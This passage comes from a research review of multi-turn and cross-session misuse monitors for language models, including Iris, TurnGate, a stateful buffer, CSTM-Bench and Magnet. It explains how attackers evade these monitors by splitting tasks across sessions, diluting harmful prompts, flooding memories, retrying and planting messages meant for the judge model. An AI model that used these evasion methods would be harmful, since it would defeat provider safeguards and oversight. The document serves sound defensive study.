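In another test, the researchers replayed recorded attacks by an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. The attacker had succeeded against Beam in 8.27% of attempts. Iris flagged most of these successes by the end of the successful turn, leaving only 0.56% of all attempts as unflagged successes. The reduction is large, but the attacker had never faced Iris and so could not adapt to it. The attacker still had at least one unflagged success on 16 of the 88 harmful tasks.

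Iris raised far fewer false alarms in ordinary programming than in the main test, which was meant to be difficult. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, about 18, compared with 5.44% of the harmless sessions in the main test. The rate also varied within the main test, from 2.5% of the harmless sessions from Reflection AI's own automated attacker to 6.9% of those from deployment.

Language models that judged each coding session as a whole did better still, flagging at most three sessions (0.09%). But they gave each session a single score, or took the highest score from its parts if it was too long, and used a threshold set for whole sessions, whereas Iris could raise a false alarm at any token. The coding sessions contained no misuse, so the test could not measure how much each method would have missed.

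### Labels on chunks and labels on sessions

How researchers label training data affects what a session monitor learns. Alfano and colleagues trained pairs of otherwise identical recurrent probes, one on chunk labels and the other only on whether each session contained harm. They repeated this at three learning rates and measured partial AUC over false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so it can be read like an ordinary AUC.

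| Training labels | Picking out harmful requests | Picking out harmful help from the model | Picking out harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| On chunks | 0.89–0.90 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.94–0.95 |
| On sessions | 0.60–0.65 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.95–0.96 |

Session labels were slightly better for recognising that a session contained harm but much worse for locating the harm within it. This makes sense because a probe trained on session labels can succeed by giving a high score anywhere in a harmful session, including to the innocent setup before the harmful request. That may be good enough for sending sessions to a reviewer, but a system that cuts off replies must locate the harm.

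Even chunk labels don't make the timing exact. At the 5% setting, Iris's first flag fell within the first harmful chunk in 1,586 of the 2,828 harmful sessions. It came earlier in 279 and later in 795, and Iris never flagged the other 168.

Shen and colleagues found a related trade-off with TurnGate, a monitor that checks each answer before the user sees it. They collected 16,000 dialogues about chemistry and cybersecurity. In half of them, an automated attacker spread a harmful goal over several questions, and the researchers recorded the critical turn in each. The other half used similar technical language for harmless purposes.

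They then trained the same small language model in different ways. When trained with one label per dialogue, the model missed 8.9% of attacks, meaning it failed to block them by the critical turn, but it let only 60.9% of harmless dialogues finish. It blocked 63% of attacks too early, before the user had enough information to do harm. TurnGate missed 17.7% of attacks, blocked 41% too early, and let 83.4% of harmless dialogues finish.

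Both versions read the conversation history, so this comparison measures the effect of training, not the effect of judging whole dialogues instead of single turns. Turn labels explain only part of TurnGate's performance. Ordinary training on those labels produced a monitor that let 93% of harmless dialogues finish but missed 74% of attacks. Giving more weight to the most serious mistakes cut the misses to 38%. The final improvement came from reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for blocking at the right turn and penalized it for blocking too early or too late.

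An older classifier, Llama Guard 3, received the dialogue, the new question and the proposed answer, and still missed 99.8% of the attacks.

TurnGate has serious weaknesses. It interrupted about one harmless dialogue in six, although the researchers had chosen dialogues that were hard to tell from attacks. When they trained it only on chemistry, it missed half of the cybersecurity attacks. Blocking at the right turn is also less useful if the user can return to the previous turn and ask differently. An attacker that could do this achieved 26% of its goals in one round of attempts and just under 68% in five rounds.

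### What happens in long sessions

All the monitors in the main comparison for Iris became worse at identifying harmful chunks as the amount of text before those chunks increased, though Iris stayed ahead throughout. Alfano and colleagues do not attribute this decline to length alone. Requests late in a long agent session may differ in kind from early ones, which may make them harder to judge. The researchers limited the analysis to sessions from their automated attacker, so the data source stayed the same, but the content still varied. Only 29 of those sessions had harmful or harmless chunks with at least 128,000 tokens before them, so the estimate for the longest sessions is imprecise.

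A cleaner test would keep the important detail the same and change only the amount of surrounding text. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) came closer to this with artificial agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. The important detail appeared halfway through, and the surrounding turns gave no clue to the correct verdict. When the monitors had the information they needed to interpret the detail, two of the seven were near-perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones. Others showed no such drop, so the average decline did not match that of any one model. The short-session results did not show which two would fail.

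These sessions were artificial, but they suggest that some monitors can fail in long sessions even when the content is no harder. A provider therefore needs to test its monitor, including for false alarms, on sessions as long as the ones its customers run. In coding sessions of more than 128,000 tokens, Iris raised fewer false alarms than the memoryless and weighted-average probes, but there were only 339 such sessions and the estimates were uncertain.

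### When the user starts a new conversation

The user usually decides where a session ends, which limits what any session monitor can connect. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a test built around harmful agent tasks, such as stealing data or falsifying audit records. A language model split each task into steps meant to look harmless. One technique was to have the agent save a revealing value to a file in one step and refer only to the file in a later one, so that the value and the operation that made it harmful never appeared in the same instruction.

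Three classifiers that saw the steps one at a time judged nearly all of them harmless. Most of the agents refused the great majority of tasks when they received the whole request, but rarely refused any step once the task was split up. This is strong evidence that judging steps separately can miss the purpose behind them.

Kothamasu and colleagues did not test a monitor on the full sequence, so their result is weaker evidence that reading the steps together would reveal the harmful purpose. The original request stated that purpose openly, whereas a monitor would have to infer it from the steps.

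They also cleared the conversation history between steps, to imitate an attacker who uses a different account for each one. The agent could still continue the work because its files and other changes remained. A session monitor would then have no more information than a message-level classifier.

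## The case for scoring an account's history

Users keep the answers they get after a conversation ends, but the model usually starts the next one with no memory of it, and a session monitor assesses each conversation without data from earlier ones. Someone can therefore collect the parts of a harmful plan over several weeks without any one session revealing it. To connect the parts, the provider needs records that span sessions.

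Brown and colleagues cite the person who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. This person had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but had not directly asked how to build a bomb. Many people have innocent reasons to ask each of these questions. The case only partly supports keeping account histories, because Brown and colleagues do not show that the questions came from separate conversations or that reading them together would have revealed the plan.

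A provider that keeps a record can also close an account after too many failed attempts. Without that record, an attacker can keep practising, and Shen and colleagues found that attackers who can rephrase and try again achieve many more of their goals.

The idea comes from research on image classifiers. An attacker who wants a remote classifier to mislabel a picture typically submits many slightly altered copies. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) therefore proposed storing each user's recent queries and closing the account when a new query is too similar to earlier ones. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reports that attackers could still get past defences of this kind. Misuse of language models is harder to detect this way, because a résumé and a set of interview answers can serve the same fraud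 without resembling each other.

### Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses

Brown and colleagues built a test of account monitoring called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). They imagine an attacker with access to a weak model that will answer anything but lacks the necessary knowledge, and a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model splits a harmful question into parts that look harmless, sends each part to the strong model separately, and combines the answers.

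The strong model's contribution, which they call misuse uplift, is

Δ(T) = r<sub>attack</sub>(T) − r<sub>weak</sub>(T)

Here r<sub>attack</sub> is the share of harmful tasks T that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r<sub>weak</sub> is the share that the weak model completes alone. Measuring uplift requires questions that the weak model gets wrong and the strong model could answer but refuses to answer. Existing tests rarely meet all these conditions. For example, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered over 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and hacking.

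The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more dangerous and more difficult. They kept a question only if three capable models (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 itself) agreed on the answer, and they treated that answer as correct. Next they discarded any question the Claude models were willing to answer. Finally, they kept the questions weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs.

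In the researchers' main count, 4,800 candidates fell to 4,042 after the agreement check, 1,227 after the refusal check and 50 biology questions at the end. Their appendix instead describes three rounds with 7,500 candidates in total, which yielded 15, 26 and 16 questions. The researchers then removed seven that were too similar to others, leaving 50. By either count, about 1% of candidates or fewer survived. The researchers also made 15 cybersecurity questions.

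A test of fifty questions is small, and models can agree on a wrong answer, especially when one of them wrote the question. Still, the filters make this test more relevant than one whose questions the guarded model would answer anyway.

The table shows the share of the biology questions that an attacker answered correctly using different guarded models. With each jailbreak, the attacker could call the guarded model up to 12 times per question. For the last column, the researchers improved the attack by training the weak model on 700 harmless examples of splitting up questions and letting it use more parts.

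| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak tested | Question split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting questions into parts helped most against GPT-5, which refused nearly all of the questions when asked them directly. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, an ordinary jailbreak worked as well as splitting or better. GPT-5 answered only about 48% of the parts, which suggests that many of them did not look innocent enough. An account monitor could use those refusals as evidence of misuse.

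The uplift depends on what else the attacker has. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, answered 73% of the biology questions both alone and with help from GPT-5, so closing an attacker's GPT-5 account would have prevented very little on these questions if the attacker also had Qwen3-235B.

### From single prompts to a buffer

To test detection, Brown and colleagues labelled a prompt harmful if it came from splitting a BSD question and harmless if it came from splitting an ordinary WMDP question. Both groups concern sensitive subjects, so a monitor cannot succeed by recognising the topic alone. Llama-Guard-3-8B, judging one prompt at a time, reached an AUC of 0.60 on the split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks.

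The researchers then trained it on a fifth of the prompts, and its AUC rose to 0.76 on split questions and 0.89 on jailbreaks. These conditions favoured the defender, because the same model had generated both the training and the test attacks. On split questions, a randomly chosen harmless part still scored above a randomly chosen harmful one about a quarter of the time.

The obvious way to give a monitor memory is to show it a user's most recent prompts. Brown and colleagues assumed it could read 30 prompts of about 1,000 tokens each at once. This worked when half of an attacker's prompts were harmful, but the attacker could defeat it by sending enough harmless prompts to push the harmful ones out of the most recent 30. Current models can read much longer histories, but a monitor can overlook the important part of a long text, as Albrethsen and colleagues found with whole conversations.

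Their alternative is a buffer that keeps the most suspicious prompts, however old they are. The trained Llama Guard scores every prompt as it arrives, and the system saves up to 30 with the highest scores. At each new query, a judge receives the saved prompts, from most to least suspicious, and decides whether the user is harmful. If so, the provider refuses all further requests. This takes one extra model call per query and far less storage than a full history.

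The researchers tested the buffer on simulated users. For each trial, they picked a harmless or harmful user at random and drew between 10 and 400 past queries. All of a harmless user's queries came from the harmless group. Each of a harmful user's queries had a set chance of being harmful, and the researchers varied that chance to imitate attackers who hide harmful requests among ordinary ones. If a user had fewer than 30 queries, the buffer held all of them.

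With the trained Llama Guard as judge, the AUC rose from 0.76 for single prompts to 0.79 for users. With Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86.

### Why the stronger judge gained more

Brown and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's better in-context learning, its ability to use new material in its input without further training. This is plausible. They had trained Llama Guard to label one prompt at a time, and recognising what 30 prompts have in common is a different task. Llama Guard was also rereading prompts that it had itself ranked as suspicious, so any ranking mistakes were likely to reappear in its verdict.

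Llama-3-70B could correct some of those mistakes. But its improvement in the buffer test does not come from memory alone, because a second model trained on this kind of attack had already selected the prompts it read. Llama-3-70B had no such help when it judged single prompts.

Some improvement would be expected from combining scores even if the judge understood nothing about how the prompts fit together. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and each score is independent of the others. A provider averages the scores of n prompts from each user, and a malicious user's n prompts include k harmful ones. If a is the AUC for single prompts, the AUC for users is

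AUC<sub>users</sub> = Φ((k / √n) × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(a))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a = 0.76 and four prompts, all harmful, the AUC for users is 0.92. If the attacker adds 396 harmless prompts, it falls to 0.56. Real scores are less convenient, since a toxicologist's prompts may all score high for the same innocent reason. The calculation still gives a useful baseline, and Brown and colleagues did not compare their buffer with a simple average.

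The simulated attackers are another reason for caution about the 0.86 figure. The researchers seem to have drawn each attacker's prompts from a common pool, whereas a real attacker would ask for the successive steps of one plan. A judge could do well in the experiment by noticing an unusual number of dangerous-sounding questions, so the result is weak evidence of whether the judge could work out what somebody was trying to build.

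### Hiding among harmless requests

The buffer resists dilution better than an average does, because low-scoring prompts never enter it. Its weakness is that the selection step can miss harmful prompts. If an attacker sends four harmful prompts and 396 harmless ones, then at an AUC of 0.76 a harmful prompt has on average about 95 harmless prompts ranked above it (0.24 × 396). The buffer holds only 30 prompts, so only some of the harmful ones will get in.

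Longer histories also make innocent users look worse. The 30 most suspicious prompts out of 400 will usually look more alarming than the top 30 out of 40. The judge therefore sees more false evidence against innocent users and less real evidence against attackers, which lowers precision. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that every monitor they tried could still raise many false alarms when the harmful prompts are diluted.

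Their appendix gives precision at thresholds that catch 90% of harmful cases:

| Share of an attacker's prompts that are harmful | Precision when judging single prompts | Precision when judging users with the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

The comparison is much weaker support than it looks for Brown and colleagues' conclusion that the buffer dramatically outperforms judging single prompts. The middle column appears to count prompts, and the last column users. A lower base rate of harmful prompts reduces precision for prompts, but it need not change how many of the simulated users are malicious, and precision for users depends on that number.

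The bottom row is especially hard to interpret. If histories contained at most 400 prompts, as the set-up describes, fewer than one in ten of these attackers would have sent any harmful prompts. A monitor could catch 90% of them only by flagging users almost indiscriminately, and its precision would then be close to the share of malicious users in the sample. The steady figures in the last column may reflect that share more than the monitor's ability to detect hidden attacks.

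Even in the top row, more than four out of five flagged users are innocent. The researchers also report a "false-positive rate" for each setting, but this is one minus precision, not the share of innocent users who would lose access.

The evidence for the buffer is stronger against attackers who send many suspicious questions close together than against patient ones who spread them out. The buffer would probably do little about the fraudulent job applicants, because it lists suspicious prompts and a request for a cover letter doesn't look suspicious. Catching them may require tracking what a user has become able to do rather than which requests looked worst.

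### Counting past violations

Providers already use account histories in a simpler way, by counting how often a user has broken the rules. OpenAI's European Union transparency report for 2024 describes an automated system that tracks each account's policy violations and warns users that OpenAI may close their accounts. After repeated misuse, a user can lose access to one or all of its services. Staff usually review the individual violations, and a person considers any appeal. The report describes how OpenAI trains these reviewers but does not give an error rate for account closures.

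OpenAI says a problematic prompt in ChatGPT will typically bring a warning or a blocked reply, and that it reserves bans for egregious behaviour. As of November 2026, its help pages also describe temporary suspensions, and permanent closure if violations continue after a warning. OpenAI lets users appeal at each stage and says that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself lead to permanent closure.

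In November 2026 OpenAI extended this approach to two kinds of serious harm. ChatGPT can now end a chat if the user appears to fixate on violence, and several such chats may lead to a temporary account pause, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). For attempts to find child sexual abuse material, Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes a warning, removal of the conversation and a 24-hour pause. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

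That sequence seems milder than a rule OpenAI has described elsewhere, under which it immediately bans accounts that upload or request such material. An immediate ban doesn't require any history. Counting violations is more useful when a single one might be a misunderstanding or a classifier's mistake.

A warning can help separate misusers from innocent users. In an invented example, a monitor flags 1,000 accounts, of which 100 are misusing the service. After a warning, it flags 60% of the misusers again but only 5% of the innocent users. That leaves 60 misusers and 45 innocent users, so precision rises from 10% to 57%.

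The improvement depends on innocent users not being flagged a second time. If their ordinary work keeps triggering the classifier, half of them might be flagged again. The second round would then include 450 innocent people, and precision would be only 12%. Repeated flags from the same classifier are therefore weaker evidence than repeated violations that a person has confirmed.

Businesses that build on OpenAI's models face stricter account enforcement. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a developer guide for GPT-5, says the company may block an end user's identifier after risky or suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. All further GPT-5 requests with that identifier then fail, and the guide says OpenAI cannot unblock an individual identifier. After repeated violations, the entire organisation can lose access. This gives a business a reason to police its own users, but customers who did nothing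 wrong could lose a service because of someone else's requests.

Counting violations lets the provider show the user a list of dates and broken rules. A warning also gives the user notice before a more serious penalty. But the count misses whatever the detection method misses, and it stays at zero if every step of a plan is permitted. An attacker who does accumulate violations may also be able to start again with a new account.

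### Inferring a pattern from permitted requests

A provider can instead check whether a set of permitted requests amounts to misuse when taken together. This is a more ambitious use of history, because the provider has not already found anything wrong. Anthropic can do this with its account-wide checks of summarised interactions.

Brown and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers divided computer intrusions into requests that seemed plausible on their own and kept track of the work across sessions. Anthropic identified and banned the accounts involved. This is good evidence that a provider can act against accounts that split misuse across requests, but weaker evidence for automated scoring of account histories. The bans don't show how many similar campaigns a monitor would miss or how many innocent users it would flag.

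At OpenAI, people make some of these judgements. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then examine the exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, send the case for closer investigation or ban the user, and a ban may extend to the same person's other accounts.

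Reviewing an account's history after a flag can protect innocent people as well as expose attackers. A novelist's account might contain months of drafts that explain an alarming question about poison. But if the initial flag depends on a single suspicious exchange, a plan made entirely of ordinary-looking requests may never reach the reviewers.

Automated systems can also consider warning signs from earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier exchanges that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern.

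Suppose a user describes wanting to hurt a former partner and, in a new conversation a week later, asks how to find out where someone lives. The second request is ordinary by itself. If ChatGPT has a note about the first conversation, it can decline to help or try to calm the situation. Information can now sometimes carry over between sessions, but only because the provider built a record to store it.

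OpenAI tested the system on conversations designed to resemble high-risk cases. Across multiple conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm. These figures are encouraging but hard to interpret without the starting rates. If they are relative gains, a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90% would be a 50% improvement.

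OpenAI also evaluated the notes more than 4,000 times, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a note can affect several later conversations, and the user may not know why the answers have changed. In everyday chats, the company found no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the notes. That is reassuring about the average user, but it is weak evidence about people whose notes are wrong.

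The penalty for a mistaken inference is mild, because the note changes how ChatGPT answers but does not by itself close the account. A ban based on the same kind of evidence would be harder to justify, because the provider could not point to a single request that broke a rule, and the user would have had no warning that permitted questions were adding up to a violation.

As of May 2026, the summaries covered only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI said it might later explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. Brown and colleagues' test covers both fields, which may be harder for this approach because a user can split up a technical task without ever expressing a harmful intention for a summary to record.

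## What a monitor should remember about an account

A provider that uses an account's history has to choose what to store, because later judgements can use only what it kept. It could keep every prompt and answer and have a model read them all. It could keep only the messages that looked most suspicious, as Brown and colleagues' buffer does. Or it could discard the text and keep a list of what the user has obtained.

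### Keeping the full log

The main argument for keeping a full log is that nobody can tell in advance which messages will matter. A question about when a company pays its suppliers looks like routine bookkeeping until the same user asks, three weeks later, for a letter in one supplier's name. If the provider deleted the question because it looked harmless, no later review can recover it.

A full record can also clear innocent people. OpenAI argues that broader context becomes more important for telling legitimate activity from misuse as AI systems take on longer tasks. Automated systems can miss a user's intent, which is partly why OpenAI has staff review flagged activity in context.

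For applications that developers build on its models, OpenAI by default keeps logs for up to 30 days. The logs can contain prompts, answers and classifier scores. Under one arrangement for customers with stricter privacy terms, the company may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. Sampling is a poor way to preserve a plan whose steps all look harmless. If a provider kept one request in ten at random, it would keep two or more steps of a four-step plan only about 5% of the time. Even a complete 30-day log loses the beginning of any longer plan.

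A model reading a long log can also overlook the few messages that matter.

### CSTM-Bench

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of a full log with a selective memory. Its benchmark, CSTM-Bench, has two sets of 54 artificial scenarios. Each scenario is a series of sessions with a company's AI agent, such as a customer-support assistant, that has a written policy on what it may do. In each set, 26 scenarios contain an attack spread over several sessions, 14 contain only ordinary work, and 14 contain harmless work that resembles an attack, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request for approval. A scenario is not quite an account history, since some attacks involve several agents or changes of identity, but the monitor faces the same question of what to keep.

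In the first set, every attack included at least one session that looked like a violation by itself. To make the harder set, Azarafrooz had Claude Opus 4.7 reword each of those sessions up to six times, until a judge reading it alone no longer flagged it as a violation. The rewording had to preserve concrete details such as web addresses, file paths and tool names. This worked for 90 of the 113 sessions.

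Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every scenario in three ways. First, it read each session alone and flagged the scenario if it judged any session bad. Second, it read the full log of users' messages in order. Third, it read a memory that held up to 50 messages. Both sets contained the same harmless scenarios, so they produced the same false alarms.

| What Claude read | Attacks caught, first set | Attacks caught, harder set | Ordinary scenarios flagged | Attack-like harmless scenarios flagged |
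|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50-item memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

On the harder set, recall fell by nearly half for both the session judge and the full-log reader, and by about a quarter for the memory. Every log fit within the model's input limit, and the longest used less than 15% of it. Azarafrooz argues that routine messages diluted the evidence. In six of the harder attacks, the session judge found a bad session, but Claude raised no alarm when it read a full log containing that session.

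The memory selects messages by how far they depart from the agent's permitted work. A language model writes examples of requests that comply with the agent's policy. Another model converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts lie close together. The system fits a bell-shaped distribution to these embeddings, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and gives a new message with embedding x the weight

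w(x) = max(0, ½(x − μ)<sup>T</sup>Σ<sup>−1</sup>(x − μ) − τ)

The cut-off τ is set so that about 90% of compliant examples get a weight of zero. Messages with zero weight never enter the memory. If the memory overflows, the system merges two entries, preferring pairs that are similar and have high weights. Claude receives the remaining messages in order of weight.

None of the attack scenarios had more than 40 messages, though, so the memory never overflowed. The improvement must have come from leaving out ordinary messages, putting the strangest ones first, or the different instructions Claude received for reading the memory. Azarafrooz acknowledges that the effect of the instructions is unknown. The result is therefore some evidence for filtering a history, but it doesn't show that 50 messages can stand in for months of activity.

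The memory's lead also came mostly from attacks that still contained a conspicuous session. In the harder set, the memory caught 13 of the 14 such attacks, and the full-log reader caught eight. Of the 12 attacks in which every session looked acceptable alone, the memory caught six and the full-log reader caught five. Filtering seems to help a model notice a suspicious message, but there is little evidence here that it helps a model connect messages that all look innocent.

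Azarafrooz advises treating every figure as directional because the samples are small. On the harder set, the memory caught seven attacks that the full-log reader missed, and missed one that the reader caught. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. Every judge was a Claude model using a first-draft prompt. Azarafrooz works at Intrinsec AI, which has published an agent plugin built around a similar memory.

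The rewording also targeted only the session judge, not the memory. An attacker who knew how the memory worked could try to make each message resemble permitted work. A customer-support agent has a narrow job, so the system can measure how far a request strays from it. This is harder with a general-purpose chatbot, where one account might legitimately contain tax questions, chemistry homework and a murder mystery.

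An attacker can also exploit full logs by writing to the model that will read them. In a final message, the attacker might claim that the earlier sessions were an authorised security drill and ask the model to withdraw its alert. Azarafrooz also describes harmless-looking pieces from separate sessions that form an instruction to the model once the log joins them. A selective memory might leave out some of these pieces, but it could well keep the message about the alert, because such a request is unusual for customer support.

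A provider can also store the whole log and show the judge only the relevant parts. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) groups earlier conversations and gives a judge the groups most relevant to a new conversation. With a hundredfold background of harmless traffic, it reached 85.0% recall, compared with 68.3% for a standard monitor. It flagged 4.3% of harmless conversations, while the standard monitor had to flag 9.0% to reach the same recall. With this approach, the provider doesn't have to decide in advance which messages will matter, but it has to keep them all.

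### A list of what the user has obtained

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman argue that selecting suspicious fragments is the wrong approach when the fragments are incriminating only in combination. Their monitor, also called Magnet, records which useful products a user has received and ignores the user's stated reasons for wanting them.

Experts first write a library of attacks and list the capabilities that each one requires. A capability here is something a session produces that the user can combine with other products, such as a document or a piece of working code. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's outputs and marks every capability in the library yes or no. This gives session j a vector v<sub>j</sub> of ones and zeros. The user's inventory is the union of these vectors:

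V = v<sub>1</sub> ∨ v<sub>2</sub> ∨ … ∨ v<sub>m</sub>

An entry in V is 1 if any session produced the corresponding capability. If an attack requires n capabilities and the user has obtained k of them, Magnet flags the user when k/n reaches a threshold that the provider sets.

Suppose experts decide that a certain fraud requires four components, A, B, C and D, and the provider sets the threshold at three of the four.

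| Session | Components produced | Session vector | Inventory so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 of 4 |
| 2 | None | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 of 4 |
| 3 | A and B | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 of 4 |
| 4 | C | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 3 of 4, flag |

The second copy of A adds nothing to the inventory, and 200 harmless sessions between the third and fourth would not have changed it either. The flag is easy to explain because the provider can name the three components and the fraud they belong to. An inventory of 1,000 capabilities takes only 125 bytes, so a provider could keep it long after deleting the conversations.

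The disadvantage is that an inventory can only grow. If the language model wrongly marks each of the four components in one harmless session out of 1,000, and these mistakes are independent, an innocent account has a 53% chance of showing at least three of the four after 1,000 sessions. The provider could remove components after a few months, but a patient attacker could then wait for them to expire.

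### What the Magnet experiments found

Before testing the monitor, Isak and Dressman measured whether splitting a task across sessions helps an attacker. They divided two harmful tasks, one involving phishing and the other an incendiary weapon, into parts. They gave the parts to nine models in a single prompt, over several turns of one conversation, or in a new session for each part. They ran every combination 20 times, for 1,080 runs in all. A run succeeded if its results earned at least half the points on a checklist.

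The average success rate was 18.7% with one turn, 26% with several turns and 37.4% with several sessions. The last increase is the most relevant to account monitoring, because the parts were the same and only the session boundaries were new. Fewer of the failed attempts were refusals when the parts went to separate sessions, which is consistent with models being more likely to refuse when the whole plan is in their context.

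Splitting made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol supplied almost nothing useful for either task in any format. The experiment shows that splitting a task across sessions can work, but with only two tasks it is weak evidence of how often it would. It also measured only what the models were willing to do and did not test whether a monitor would have caught it.

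Isak and Dressman then compared three monitors, all using Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 336 scenarios. The harmless scenarios came from ordinary WildChat conversations and from failed attack attempts. One monitor judged each session separately. Another reduced the history to the 20 messages that most resembled descriptions of known attacks and gave a single verdict on them. The third was Magnet. The recall and precision figures are based on counts of scenarios.

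| Monitor | Recall | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% | 84.0% |

Magnet's precision in the table follows from its recall and F1 score. Isak and Dressman describe the sample as balanced, and the percentages fit a split of 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios. If that split is right, judging sessions separately caught 75 attacks with three false alarms, the compressed history caught 121 with seven, and Magnet caught 126 with six. Using the history in either form caught many more attacks than judging sessions separately. The difference between Magnet and the compressed history was only five attacks and one false alarm, which could easily be chance. Precision would be much lower on real traffic, where attacks are rare.

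The compressed history was a modified version of Azarafrooz's memory. It was smaller, looked for messages that resembled attacks instead of messages that departed from permitted work, and did not merge similar entries. The comparison therefore does not test the memory in CSTM-Bench.

Merging might have mattered in another experiment, where Isak and Dressman imitated an attacker who floods the history with copies of one session's messages. They measured recall on 100 attacks:

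| Copies of the repeated session | Compressed history | Magnet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

The compressed history did at least as well with 5 to 15 copies as with one. Its recall collapsed at 20 copies, when duplicates of a single message could fill all 20 places in it. A provider might prevent this by removing duplicates before choosing what to keep. Magnet's recall did not collapse, but it still ranged from 62% to 73%. A repeated session should add nothing to an inventory, so the variation suggests the language model did not always mark the same components.

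All the monitors stayed fairly stable as Isak and Dressman added harmless sessions, so the results don't support their further argument that these sessions dilute the evidence in a compressed history.

### Intent or capability

The theoretical case for Magnet is that capability is a better signal than intent. A user can say that a request is for a class project or an authorised test, and the monitor cannot check. But if the model produces a working program, that program can do the same things whatever the user said. Isak and Dressman conclude that attackers will find it harder to disguise what they have obtained than why they wanted it.

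The harder set in CSTM-Bench gives this some support. The rewording made the sessions look like authorised work but kept the concrete details of the attack. It fooled Claude in many cases, even when Claude read the full log.

There is also evidence from single sessions, where the monitor from Pramod and colleagues that judged intent did well on decomposed misuse but barely beat guessing when an outsider had planted instructions. A version that instead judged the agent's current action had almost the same AUC on decomposed misuse, 0.952 against 0.960, and reached 0.985 on planted instructions.

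The second result does not apply directly to account histories. In those sessions the agent really did something harmful, but the user was the victim. An inventory of everything the agent produced would attribute the outsider's work to the victim. Isak and Dressman recognise the problem and suggest tracking separately whether a request came from a trusted source.

The Magnet experiment doesn't settle whether capability is a better signal than intent. The monitor that judged sessions separately also read the model's answers, so its low recall isn't evidence of how well intent works as a signal. The compressed history differed from Magnet in both the text it used and how it combined the evidence, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the text.

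The scoring also favoured Magnet. An attack counted as successful only if it produced at least half of what was on the checklist, and the harmless group included attempts that fell short. Magnet also flags users by counting components, so its method closely matched the scoring rule. If a monitor correctly recognised malicious intent in a failed attempt, the flag would have counted as a false positive, even though a provider deciding whether to close the account might want to know about the attempt.

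The test's most serious gap is that it included no innocent users who sought the same components. Isak and Dressman's examples of capabilities include email-sending code and a form that captures login details, and web developers routinely ask for both. An honest job applicant may also obtain a résumé, a cover letter and interview answers, which is much of what the fraudulent applicants obtained.

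Requiring several components before flagging an account prevents fewer false alarms than it might seem, because innocent people often need the components together. Suppose one innocent user in ten obtains each of three components. If the needs are unrelated, only one innocent user in 1,000 obtains all three. But if the same ordinary job uses all three, the figure could be close to one in ten.

A better inventory would give more weight to components that innocent users rarely obtain. A standard way to weight component i is

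weight<sub>i</sub> = log [P(i | misuser) / P(i | innocent user)]

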